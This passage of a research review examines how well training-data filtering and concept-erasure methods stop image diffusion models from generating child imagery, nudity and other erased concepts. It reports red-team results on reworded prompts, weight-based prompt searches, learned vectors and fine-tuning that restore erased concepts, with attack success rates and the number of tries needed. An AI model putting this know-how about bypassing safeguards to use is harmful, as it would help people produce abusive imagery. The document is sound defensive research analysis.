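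The filtered model still produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery when it was paired with a version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained on unfiltered data. CLIP can steer a diffusion model towards images that fit a prompt. It gave images of about the same quality when it steered a different public model, which suggests that much of the ability came from CLIP. Filtering one model's data therefore does not remove what another component has learned. This matters more widely because most developers reuse a pretrained text encoder.

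Filtering also made the model less capable. The researchers trained a second model of the same size on the full dataset, with the same training settings. Both could make realistic images, but the unfiltered one was much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. An image model that can't draw people would also be of little use to most customers.

In November 2022 Stability AI tried a narrower filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0. It used LAION's automatic detector to remove sexual content from the training data, but kept images of children. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained the choice on Discord: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*).

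The filter removed much more than pornography. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company loosened the filter to reduce false positives and made version 2.1 by fine-tuning version 2.0 on the larger set of images.

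Both versions could still generate nudity. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) concludes from version 2.1 that simple dataset filtering is insufficient. Lu and colleagues describe that version as retrained from scratch, but Stability AI says it fine-tuned version 2.0 with the looser filter, which makes 2.1 a poor test of filtering.

Version 2.0 is a better test, but it also had a new text encoder. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that Mostaque attributed the model's reduced ability to imitate artists and celebrities to the way it encoded data, not to filtering. The encoder could also have affected how often the model drew nudity, so the drop in nudity that Gandikota and colleagues measured between versions 1.4 and 2.0 can't be credited to the filter alone.

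### A security game and a search for children

The most thorough test of filtering for image models is a study by Creţu and colleagues, released in December 2025 and accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They isolated the effect of filtering by training pairs of models that differed only in their data. They filtered out images of children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition includes drawings of children, as well as pictures that show only part of a child's body.

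They began by defining failure as a game, in the style of cryptography. In each round:

1. The adversary may adapt the model, for example by fine-tuning it.
2. The adversary draws a prompt and some starting noise from a chosen strategy.
3. The model generates one image.
4. The adversary wins if the image has the desired properties.

The simplest version of the last step is to check only whether the image is CSAM. A stricter version can add requirements such as photorealism. The chance of winning one round then determines how many tries are needed for a 95% chance of success. Nobody can test every prompt and every way of adapting a model, so playing the game can show that a defence fails but can't prove that it works.

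A filter must first detect which images show children. The team tested more than 20 detection methods, including age estimators, keyword searches, language models that read captions and models that answer questions about pictures. They tested them on hand-labelled samples of 10,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M, a collection of web images with cleaned-up captions, and 2,000 from LAION-Face, a set of web images in which software had detected a human face. For each type of method, the table shows the one that found the most children.

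| What the method examined | CC3M: images of children found | CC3M: other images wrongly flagged | LAION-Face: images of children found | LAION-Face: other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Suppose 7% of LAION-5B's English pairs show children, as in CC3M. Even the best method, which misses 6.1% of such images, would then leave about 10 million in the dataset.

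Nearly two-thirds of the images the same method removed from CC3M contained no child. The best methods are also slow. Creţu and colleagues estimate that checking LAION-5B's English images one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. Running many checks in parallel shortens the wait but costs more. For LAION-Face, the team used a method that needed less computation and found 87.3% of the children, but it still took eight high-end processors nine days.

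### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues then trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design on filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. As is usual, they trained only the denoising network from scratch. The models in each pair shared starting weights, training settings and data order, so any consistent difference between them should come from the filter.

Because testing the models on abuse material would have been illegal and unethical, the researchers used a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. Like the real target, it combines the filtered concept with a second one that changes how a person looks. They recruited 1,135 people to judge the images, and each image received about five ratings. A rating counted as a success for the adversary if the rater was at least slightly confident that the image showed a child wearing glasses.

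| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images of children left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Tries for a 95% chance, using a prepared set of prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Tries for a 95% chance, using an automated prompt search | 9 | 7 |
| Average perceived age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average perceived age, filtered model with the prepared prompts | 15.0 | 15.4 |

Twelve tries correspond to a success rate of roughly 23% per image, and seven to about 37%. Filtering did make the task harder, lowering raters' confidence that they were looking at a child wearing glasses by 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for CC3M and 2.1 for LAION-Face. But filtering offers little protection by itself if a dozen tries are enough to overcome it.

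The filter also made the children that still appeared look much older, an effect that the number of tries doesn't measure. After adjusting for style and quality, the researchers estimated the gap at more than seven years with the prepared prompts and about six and a half with the automated search. The law protects everyone under 18, so these images still count as failures of the filter. But their average perceived age was about 15, so some must have been hard to tell from pictures of young adults, and the "slightly confident" threshold counts doubtful cases as successful tries. The filtered models had therefore lost more of their ability to draw young children than the figure of 12 tries suggests.

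### Fine-tuning and perfect filtering

Most of that protection disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary images of children. The CC3M model then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart to produce the proxy, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. Raters were still slightly less confident about the filtered models' images, and the children in them looked 2.6 years older for CC3M and 3.3 for LAION-Face. The abstract's phrase "no protection to open-weight models" is a little too strong for the images but fairly describes the effort needed to produce them.

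The fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one processor, while training each original model took five days on four. Fine-tuning therefore used about 1/1,800 of the processor time, though the processors were of different types. Creţu and colleagues' standard for open weights is that adapting a model should take about as much computing as training one, and child filtering fell far short of it.

They also tested personalisation, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model one person's appearance, and found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. The test used only ten images per person from each model and five raters from the team, so it could have missed a modest effect.

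A supporter of filtering could reply that the filter had missed thousands of children in the data, and that a perfect filter would work. To test this, the researchers chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model could not have seen it in training. Even detailed prompts never produced the character. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 generated images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

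The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "little cat", which might have helped the model. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled. Fine-tuning the denoising network taught the model to draw the character in a forest, but it didn't consistently draw the character with glasses. When they fine-tuned the text encoder as well, the success rate rose to 85 of 100, almost the same as with the real name.

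This is good evidence that the complete absence of a concept from the training data doesn't prevent someone from adding it later, but it doesn't establish that every missing concept is equally easy to add. Stable Diffusion could already generate cats and cartoons, so Sprigatito was easy to add. The same would probably be true of children for a model trained on adults but no children. A model like the filtered GLIDE, trained without any people, would have much more to learn, and Creţu and colleagues did not test one.

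The protection from filtering also depends on how hard the missing images are to obtain. Filtering out images that are rare and tightly controlled could force an adversary to do a lot of work to replace them. Ordinary photographs of children are easy to find, so withholding the concept "child" gives unusually little protection when the model's weights are public.

### Damage to harmless images

Filtering also removes whatever else the discarded pictures show. To measure the effect, Creţu and colleagues prompted each of their models with "playground", "woman" and "mother", generating 50 images per word.

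Filtering made the LAION-Face model much worse at drawing playgrounds, and raters' confidence that an image showed one fell by 2.3 points. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and in a playground that face is usually a child's, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. The filtered CC3M model showed no significant loss. More than half of CC3M's images contain no people, which presumably left enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

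After filtering, raters were more confident that the CC3M model's pictures of mothers showed an adult woman. But the women looked 12.5 years older on CC3M and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face. The filtered LAION-Face model was also more likely to draw women and mothers as paintings or other stylised figures instead of photographs.

False positives might explain these changes, so the team trained two more models with detectors that wrongly flagged fewer images. On LAION-Face, this removed the significant changes in mothers' ages and in the style of the women. On CC3M, however, the model now produced significantly fewer playgrounds. Some damage therefore seems to come from removing the children themselves, which a more precise detector would not prevent.

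Most of this would not have shown up in a standard measure of image quality, which was used to compare generated pictures with four sets of real ones. Only two of the eight comparisons between filtered and unfiltered models showed a significant change.

### From glasses to commercial models

The experiment shows directly that "child" survived an imperfect filter and came back after fine-tuning, and these findings don't depend much on the choice of glasses as a proxy. That choice matters more when judging whether a model can combine "child" with another concept. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and both datasets contain many people wearing them, while abuse material is more complex. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's ability to produce children wearing glasses may not match its ability to produce abuse material, and that the law prevents them from checking. Their images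 also mostly show faces, and everyone whose body is visible is clothed. A small model that can add glasses to a child might fail at a harder combination, so the proxy may overstate the danger from models of this size.

The researchers argue that the task would be no harder with a commercial model than in their CC3M tests, because more images of children remain after filtering a larger dataset and larger models combine concepts better. As support, they cite the drop from 12 tries on CC3M to 9 on LAION-Face.

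That comparison can't separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of the proportion of images showing children, because the two datasets differ in both. The team estimates that, after filtering, children appeared in about 0.6% of the images in CC3M and 2.1% of those in LAION-Face. The proportion was more than three times as high in LAION-Face partly because its filter was worse and partly because the dataset consists of faces.

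A commercial developer could also buy a better filter. The team's chosen detector used a 2023 model with only 7 billion parameters to answer questions about pictures. Creţu and colleagues mention concurrent work that reports a detection rate of 99%, although on an easier test that left out drawings and used only images whose captions contained certain words. At that rate, LAION-5B's English images would still include about 1.6 million children, under the same assumption as before. It is unclear whether that is enough for a model to learn the concept well. The researchers acknowledge that an imperfect filter might remove enough images to make prompting alone fail.

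The broad conclusion still seems likely to hold for models with open weights, because the Sprigatito test used a full-sized commercial model and a filter that had effectively missed nothing. It is less certain for hosted models, where users can't retrain the model and a better filter might make a large difference. Hosted services usually have other safeguards too, and Creţu and colleagues tested filtering only on its own. They doubt that small barriers would deter highly motivated people, but say there is no agreed standard for how much difficulty is enough.

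The study also tests only one way to make the separation that Thorn recommends, which is removing images of children. A developer can instead keep those images and remove adult sexual content, as Stability AI tried to do and as Black Forest Labs does, at least in part, for FLUX.2. Some results should still apply, including the finding that fine-tuning can add a missing concept, but the detection rates and side effects would differ.

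### Filtering and tuning on the same model

No published study seems to compare filtering with post-hoc tuning on the same image model. Studies usually compare a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with version 2.0 or 2.1, which differ from it in their text encoder and training as well as their data. The tuned model generally produces fewer nude images, but this doesn't establish that tuning would beat a good filter applied to the same model's training data.

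One reason for the gap is the computation required. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) calls dataset filtering computationally demanding and often impractical for large diffusion models, and few academic groups can train such a model even once. Creţu and colleagues' models are small enough to make the experiment practical, though. A team could take one of the unfiltered models, erase "child" from it with ESD or UCE, and compare it with the matching model trained on filtered data. Counting how many attempts it takes to get the proxy from each model, before and after the same fine-tuning, would directly measure how much protection comes from never having learned the concept.

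## Do tuned models withstand hostile prompts, and at what cost?

Developers usually test erasure on prompts that name the unwanted concept or come from ordinary users, and most methods do well on these. But someone who wants the concept back will keep trying other wordings, and critics of erasure argue that this usually works. Supporters reply that tuning a model on hostile prompts can teach it to resist them.

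The answer depends on whether people reword prompts by hand or run an automated search, which may also use the model's weights.

### Rewording by hand

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) measured how well plain descriptions bring back erased concepts. They used five methods to erase 206 concepts, including everyday objects, celebrities, art styles and logos. They then prompted for each concept by name and with descriptions that avoided the name. A description of a dog, for example, might mention a wagging tail and a love of walks. The table shows how often a classifier still found the erased object in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over 79 kinds of object.

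| Model | Asked for by name | Asked for by synonym | Asked for by long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 94.3% | 59.1% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 29.5% |

MACE removed more than 98% of the objects that the untuned model would have drawn from their names, but only about 62% of those it would have drawn from long descriptions. Four native English speakers who checked a sample of the descriptions picked the right concept from five options 93% of the time.

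Small differences between the methods mean little here because the classifier is less reliable on images from edited models. According to *EMMA*'s supplement, the classifier's labels had an overlap of 0.97 with human labels (where 1 is a perfect match) for the untuned model's images, but only 0.68 for images from the three edited models.

Prompts can evade an erasure by naming a specific member of the erased category, which is even simpler than describing the object. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased broad categories such as "vehicle" and then asked the edited models for members of those categories, such as a car. They tested six methods, two of which (AdvUnlearn and RECE) use hostile inputs during tuning. In seven of the 11 categories, every edited model still drew something from the erased category more than 80% of the time.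 The lowest rate for any method and category was 57%.

A developer who wanted to block vehicles would presumably list cars, buses and trucks too, but long lists cause problems. When Saha and colleagues tried to erase "couch" and all 63 of its variants in size, colour and material at once, the models still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, though models edited with RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects.

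### Automated search

Researchers test tuned models against automated attacks in two main ways. In the easier test, they try hostile prompts prepared against other models, which a user of a hosted service could also do. In the harder test, a program uses the tuned model's weights, without changing them, to search for prompts that defeat that model.

Two papers from 2026 tested most of the main erasure methods on both hostile and harmless prompts after erasing nudity. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues) used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang) used version 1.4. Both used NudeNet to detect nudity. The attack columns give the share of hostile prompts that produced a flagged image, and the last two columns give the CLIP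 score on harmless prompts (higher is better).

| Model | Prepared prompts (Mansi) | Prepared prompts (Lee) | Search using the weights (Mansi) | Search using the weights (Lee) | CLIP score (Mansi) | CLIP score (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 96.8% | 67.9% | 79.7% | 78.2% | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| ESD | 87.3% | 57.4% | 76.1% | 74.7% | 30.7 | 31.3 |
| UCE | 86.7% | 11.6% | 43.0% | 35.2% | 30.2 | 30.6 |
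| RECE | 67.5% | 0.4% | 65.5% | 21.8% | 30.9 | 27.7 |
| MACE | 37.7% | 1.6% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| SalUn | 26.4% | 0.9% | 32.0% | 9.8% | 26.2 | 29.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 27.3% | not tested | 21.1% | not tested | 28.6 | not tested |

In both papers, a search that used the model's weights succeeded against ESD nearly as often as against the untuned model. Yet ESD had cut nudity to 2.5% of images in Xiang and colleagues' test with ordinary prompts. So the critics are right that a tuned model's success on ordinary prompts can be a very poor guide to its performance on hostile ones.

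The two papers report very different results for the other methods. Prepared prompts defeated UCE 86.7% of the time in one and 11.6% in the other. Part of the reason may be that Lee and colleagues gave every method they trained a list of nine terms to erase, while Mansi and colleagues describe the target only as "Nudity". The two teams also counted different body parts. For instance, only Mansi and colleagues' rule would flag an exposed armpit.

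The longer list could also explain why RECE lowered the CLIP score by 3.8 points in Lee and colleagues' test but by only 0.4 in the other paper's. The two papers may, in effect, have tested a strong and a weak setting of the same method.

NudeNet's errors don't explain why ESD did so much worse than the rest. Lee and colleagues also used a general-purpose vision model to rate the safety of images generated from another set of prepared prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. The untuned model averaged 1.2 and ESD 1.4, while UCE, MACE, RECE and SalUn scored between 4.3 and 4.9.

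A low success rate for one attack can also be misleading. Mansi and colleagues tried a second search that used the weights, and it defeated SalUn only 1.3% of the time, while the search in the table succeeded 32.0% of the time. An adversary can choose the attack, so a defence's worst result is more informative than its average. Among the older methods they tested, AdvUnlearn had the lowest worst-case attack success rate, at 27.3%.

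Mansi and colleagues' own method, TRuST, did far better. Unlike SalUn, which chooses the weights to change only once, TRuST recalculates after every step which cross-attention weights matter most to the concept, because the set of important weights shifts as the model changes. Prepared prompts defeated it 6.2% of the time, and the search in the table did so 1.2% of the time. Its CLIP score was 30.95. Training took about 43 minutes on one high-end processor.

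TRuST has the lowest attack success rates in Mansi and colleagues' comparison, but another experiment in the same paper gives some reason for caution. In that experiment, the same kind of search defeated TRuST 4.9% of the time, a higher rate than in the comparison. At that rate, someone who wanted a 95% chance of success would need to run the search on about 60 prompts, rather than about 250 at the lower rate. The researchers' copy of AdvUnlearn also may not have been working properly, since it produced nudity on 26% of the I2P prompts, compared with 17.9% for the untuned model.

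### Training against an attacker

AdvUnlearn comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. It borrows adversarial training from research on image classifiers, where developers attack a model during training so that it learns to resist. The usual form is a min-max problem:

min over the weights, max over hostile prompts c′, of harm(weights, c′)

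The inner part finds the worst prompt for the current model, and the outer part changes the weights to make that worst case less bad. Zhang and colleagues loosened this so that attacker and defender each have their own goal. The attacker looks for a prompt c′, close to the concept c, that minimises

‖ε̂(z, c′) − ε*(z, c)‖²

As before, ε̂ is the tuned model's noise prediction and ε* the original's. The quantity is small when the altered prompt makes the tuned model behave as the original did when asked for the concept. The defender then changes the weights to minimise

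(ESD's loss, with c′ in place of c) + γ · ‖ε̂(z, k) − ε*(z, k)‖²

where k stands for harmless prompts and γ sets how strongly to protect them. The new weights call for a new attack, so the two steps alternate 1,000 times.

Zhang and colleagues developed the method in stages. They used each version to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the table shows how well the resulting models withstood a search for hostile prompts that used their weights.

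| Version | Part of the model that changes | Attack success rate | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | none | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | denoising network | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with hostile prompts | denoising network | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| ESD with hostile and harmless prompts | denoising network | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| ESD with hostile and harmless prompts (AdvUnlearn) | text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

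Training on hostile prompts alone made the model more robust but worsened its images. Adding harmless prompts to the training restored image quality but lost most of the added robustness. The improvement came from moving the training to the text encoder, which also has fewer weights to train. Plain ESD on the text encoder blocked almost all hostile prompts, but mostly because it badly damaged the model.

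The percentages fit a set of 142 prompts, the number Lee and colleagues used for the same search. If so, the search succeeded against AdvUnlearn on 30 of them, with a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, so the drop from 73% is real. But if prompts succeed independently, someone with a private copy would need to run the search on only about 13 prompts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

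AdvUnlearn did better on other concepts. Attacks on Van Gogh's style succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 36% for ESD, and attacks on churches succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 60%. A stronger attack, which feeds the model vectors that need not match any typed word, raised AdvUnlearn's rates to 39% for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh and 36% for churches.

Training took 1,000 rounds of 78.6 seconds each, or nearly 22 hours in total, on one workstation graphics processor. Replacing 30 attack steps with one cuts this to about 3.4 hours but raises the attack success rate to 28.9%. The training time is less of a burden if developers can reuse the encoder in other models. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the original model, the encoder cut attack success from 95.7% to 16.2% without further training. In DreamShaper, which differs more, the rate fell only from 90.1% to 61.3%.

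### Searching first, erasing once

AdvUnlearn attacks and repairs the same model throughout training, and the damage from each repair can build up. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) instead works in two stages. The first repeatedly attacks and re-erases a model, but only to collect inputs that bring the concept back. The second uses all of these inputs to erase the concept in a single round of fine-tuning. To limit the damage, the second stage also uses an "anchor", a related concept that the model should keep. Srivatsan and colleagues found STEREO more robust than seven other methods, whether or not the attacker had access to the weights.

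*SuMa* (2025), a later paper by another team, supports the claim about robustness. In its tests, STEREO withstood an attack that feeds in vectors instead of words, while RACE, another method that trains against attacks, did not. But STEREO reduced image quality. *SuMa* reports that its own method achieves about the same robustness with less damage by steering the concept to a close neighbour, so that a request for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck.

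STEREO's search stage attacks and re-erases the model several times, so it must take longer than a single edit. Other robust methods give a rough idea of the difference. When Li and colleagues timed several methods under the same conditions, UCE took 2 minutes and ESD 44, while two newer methods, TRCE and Co-Erasing, took 113 and 121 minutes.

### Repeating the edit

RECE gets some of the benefit of adversarial training without any training. It starts with a UCE edit, which replaces an old matrix W₀ with a new one, W. It then looks for a text vector c′ that makes the new matrix produce what the old one produced for the erased concept c, by minimising

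‖Wc′ − W₀c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

The second term keeps c′ from growing too large. Like UCE's formula, this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. RECE adds c′ to the list of things to erase, repeats the edit, and looks for another such vector. Its developers report that the whole process takes about three seconds.

A small example shows both why this helps and what it costs. Suppose the original matrix turns three numbers into two:

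| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The concept to erase is (1, 0, 0), which gives (1, 0), and the developer wants to keep (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). UCE replaces the 1 in the top row with a zero, so the concept now gives (0, 0), as intended. But the vector (0, 0, 2) still gives (1, 0), the erased concept's original output. If λ is close to zero, RECE finds that vector and adds it to the erase list.

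The vector (0, 0, 2) points in the same direction as a concept the developer wants to keep, so the next edit is a compromise that reduces the 0.5 in the top row to 0.1. This weakens the route back to the erased concept by 80%, but it weakens the harmless concept by the same amount.

It is unclear how much RECE improves on UCE. In Lee and colleagues' test, RECE's extra edits cut the success rate of the weight-based search from 35.2% to 21.8%. In Mansi and colleagues' test, the same kind of search succeeded more often against RECE (65.5%) than against UCE (43.0%), but a second weight-based search succeeded less often against RECE (38.0%) than against UCE (66.7%).

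### Damage to harmless pictures

Most of these papers measure damage with FID and the CLIP score, which can miss whether a model still puts a picture together correctly. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tests this on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited with 17 methods for erasing nudity. The models were given harmless prompts, such as a green banana and a brown dog, that specified colours, numbers and positions.

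The table covers some of the methods. The first column is for 200 sexual prompts from I2P, all of which produced nudity in the untuned model. The next four columns show how scores changed from the untuned model. The overall score also includes shape, texture and other skills.

| Model | I2P prompts blocked | Right colours | Right number | Right position (2D) | Overall composition | FID (lower is better) |
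|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0% | – | – | – | – | 17.9 |
| UCE | 93.5% | −2% | −4% | −22% | +1% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −27% | −10% | −26% | −11% | 18.0 |
| RECE | 97.5% | −12% | −3% | −28% | −5% | 17.8 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −26% | −20% | −53% | −17% | 18.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −52% | −50% | −56% | −37% | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 100% | −66% | −51% | −76% | −48% | 23.0 |
| ACE | 99.5% | −2% | +1% | −31% | 0% | 18.3 |

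AdvUnlearn's results are the most worrying, because it lost about half its ability to match colours and count objects while its FID hardly changed. On a second benchmark, it drew a single object correctly 93% of the time, slightly more often than the untuned model, but two objects together only 20% of the time, down from 35%. A developer who checked only FID would have thought the damage was slight. Similar damage could go unnoticed in newer work, such as Li et al.'s *AEGIS*, which claims that a method can greatly reduce attack success while keeping or improving FID and CLIP scores.

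The losses on position are harder to interpret because Stable Diffusion 1.4 was never good at it. On the second benchmark, UCE's score for position fell by 38.5%, which is consistent with a drop from 13 correct pictures out of 400 to 8.

Komaei Koma and colleagues call the trade-off between erasure and composition consistent, but ACE is a clear exception, with almost complete erasure and no overall loss in composition. It did do worse on prompts close to the erased concept. The researchers removed the nudity from the 200 sexual prompts, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man", and measured how well the pictures matched the new prompts. ACE's score fell by 15%, UCE's by 2% and AdvUnlearn's by 65%. The study didn't include hostile prompts, so ACE may still be less robust than AdvUnlearn.

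Other tests also found that erasing a concept makes models worse at drawing similar ones. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia erased an object, then asked for five similar ones, such as a motorbike after erasing "bicycle". The untuned model drew these 94.5% of the time, UCE 86.0%, MACE 79.4% and ESD 74.6%. The three edited models drew unrelated objects 88% to 93% of the time.

Saha and colleagues found larger losses with prompts that combined an object with sizes, colours and materials. For objects the model should have kept, the share of pictures that showed the intended object fell from about 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 60% with the other five methods.

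They also found that properties of the missing object can move to its neighbours. When they erased "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird, some models drew a wooden bird. Such leaks happened in 35% of the untuned model's pictures, because early Stable Diffusion models often mix up adjectives. After erasure, the share rose to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM). Maps of the model's attention suggest that the word "wooden", which was still in the prompt, acted on the bird because there was no bench to apply to.

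The main *EMMA* paper reports that edited models take at least twice as long to make an image, but this slowdown is probably not caused by erasure itself. The paper's supplement shows that four of the five methods leave the amount of arithmetic per image unchanged, and attributes the extra time mostly to how the researchers' code ran the models.

### Evidence for a smaller price

The best case that the trade-off is avoidable comes from Lee and colleagues' own method, HiRM. It changes only the first layer of the text encoder, where earlier work had located information about visual features, but sets its training target at the last layer, where the encoder has combined the meanings of the words. For example, training moves the last layer's representation of "Van Gogh" towards that of "painting". Nudity has no obvious replacement, so HiRM sets the target by subtracting the average difference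 between the representations of prompts with and without nudity. A second version uses random targets.

To measure side effects, Lee and colleagues erased ten objects and three art styles, one at a time, and after each erasure asked the model for the other 12 concepts. A classifier recognised these in 81.1% of HiRM's pictures, compared with 75.0% for UCE, 71.7% for RECE and 52.8% for STEREO. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier study by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, so small differences may reflect the set-up, but the 28-point gap between HiRM and STEREO is hard to explain that way. However, in tests that bypass the prompt, less of the erased concept came back with STEREO than with HiRM.

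HiRM held up about as well as AdvUnlearn against hostile nudity prompts. The weight-based search succeeded 19.0% of the time and prepared prompts 3.3%. HiRM's CLIP score fell from 31.5 to 30.6, while AdvUnlearn's fell from 31.1 to 29.0 in a test by AdvUnlearn's developers. Komaei Koma and colleagues did not test HiRM, so its effect on counting and colours is unknown. HiRM makes a model robust with less damage than STEREO causes, but it is still a weak barrier against someone with a private copy, who can run the weight-based search.

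HiRM can also be added to a model that already has another kind of erasure. Lee and colleagues tried this on FLUX.1 [dev], a newer model that reads prompts through two text encoders, only one of which HiRM changes. On one set of prepared prompts, the untuned model produced nudity 88.4% of the time. The random-target version of HiRM alone cut this to 37.9%, and ESD alone cut it to 41.1%. Together they cut it to 12.6%, with almost no further change in the CLIP score. The combination is most useful where a company controls the whole system, because anyone running the model privately can restore the original text encoder, leaving only ESD's protection.

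## Is an erased concept removed or only hidden?

A tuned model that does not draw an erased concept in response to any hostile prompt may have lost the ability to draw it, or only the connection from the prompt to that ability. The difference matters once the weights are public, because people who want the concept back only have to find another way to reach a hidden ability, but have to train a lost one into the model again.

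Researchers study this with probes, which try to bring back an erased concept by means other than an ordinary prompt. However, many probes give the model help that may itself contain the concept.

### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu et al., NeurIPS 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method might work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the method interferes with how the prompt steers the image, so the model makes an image of something else. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes less likely to make images of the concept at all, even without a prompt.

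Bayes' rule separates the two. The probability of an image x for a prompt c is proportional to

P(x) · P(c | x)

How likely a model is to produce an image from a prompt depends on how likely it is to make that image without any prompt and on how well the prompt fits the image. Removal shrinks the first factor, while avoidance changes the second.

Suppose the original model draws a church in 1 of every 1,000 pictures without a prompt, and in 95 of every 100 when the prompt asks for one. The word "church" then raises the odds from 1:999 to 19:1, multiplying them by about 19,000. An edit could reduce prompted churches to 4 in 100 by cutting that multiplier to about 42 and leaving unprompted churches at 1 in 1,000. It could get the same result by keeping the multiplier and making unprompted churches about 450 times rarer, or roughly two in a million.

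An ordinary test would give both edited models the same score. But if someone found a new input that steered the models toward churches as strongly as the old word did, the first model would go back to drawing churches 95 times out of 100, while the second would still draw them 4 times out of 100.

What the model draws in place of an erased concept should also differ depending on whether the concept was removed or only hidden. If churches were removed, the prompt still steers the model towards them, so it should draw something similar to a church, and much the same thing each time. If the model can still draw churches but has been trained to avoid them, it isn't steered towards any particular alternative, so its substitutes should vary more. Removal may also do more harm to similar concepts, because they share features with the erased one.

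### Seven methods and thirteen concepts

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using UCE, RECE, both versions of ESD, STEREO and two simpler methods, gradient ascent and task vectors. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on pictures of the concept, so the model gets worse at generating them. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept, records how the weights moved, and moves the original weights the opposite way.

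The probes ask four questions:

- Can an optimised input bring the concept back? The team tested searched prompts and learned vectors, which are fitted to pictures of the concept and need not match any word.
- Can visual context bring it back, such as a picture with a piece missing or one that the original model has begun?
- Can a change to the denoising path bring it back, with the same prompt as before?
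- How do the model's substitutes change as the erasure gets stronger?

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. In the two "begun" columns, the original model did the first 10% or 20% of the denoising steps and the edited model did the rest. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts the model should have kept.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned vectors | Searched prompts | Extra noise | Begun (10%) | Begun (20%) | Unrelated concepts |
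|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
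| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

On ordinary prompts, all seven methods score similarly, between 0% and 4.4%, but with learned vectors their scores range from 0.6% to 71.2%. UCE and ESD-x, which change only cross-attention, behave as expected if the model is avoiding the concept. STEREO and gradient ascent come closer to removing it, but they damage unrelated concepts the most.

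A model so damaged that it draws everything badly will fail every probe, whether or not it has lost the erased concept. Dividing each model's learned-vector result by its accuracy on unrelated concepts roughly corrects for this. UCE then scores 95%, ESD-u 45%, STEREO 12% and gradient ascent 1%, so general damage explains little of the gap between UCE and STEREO.

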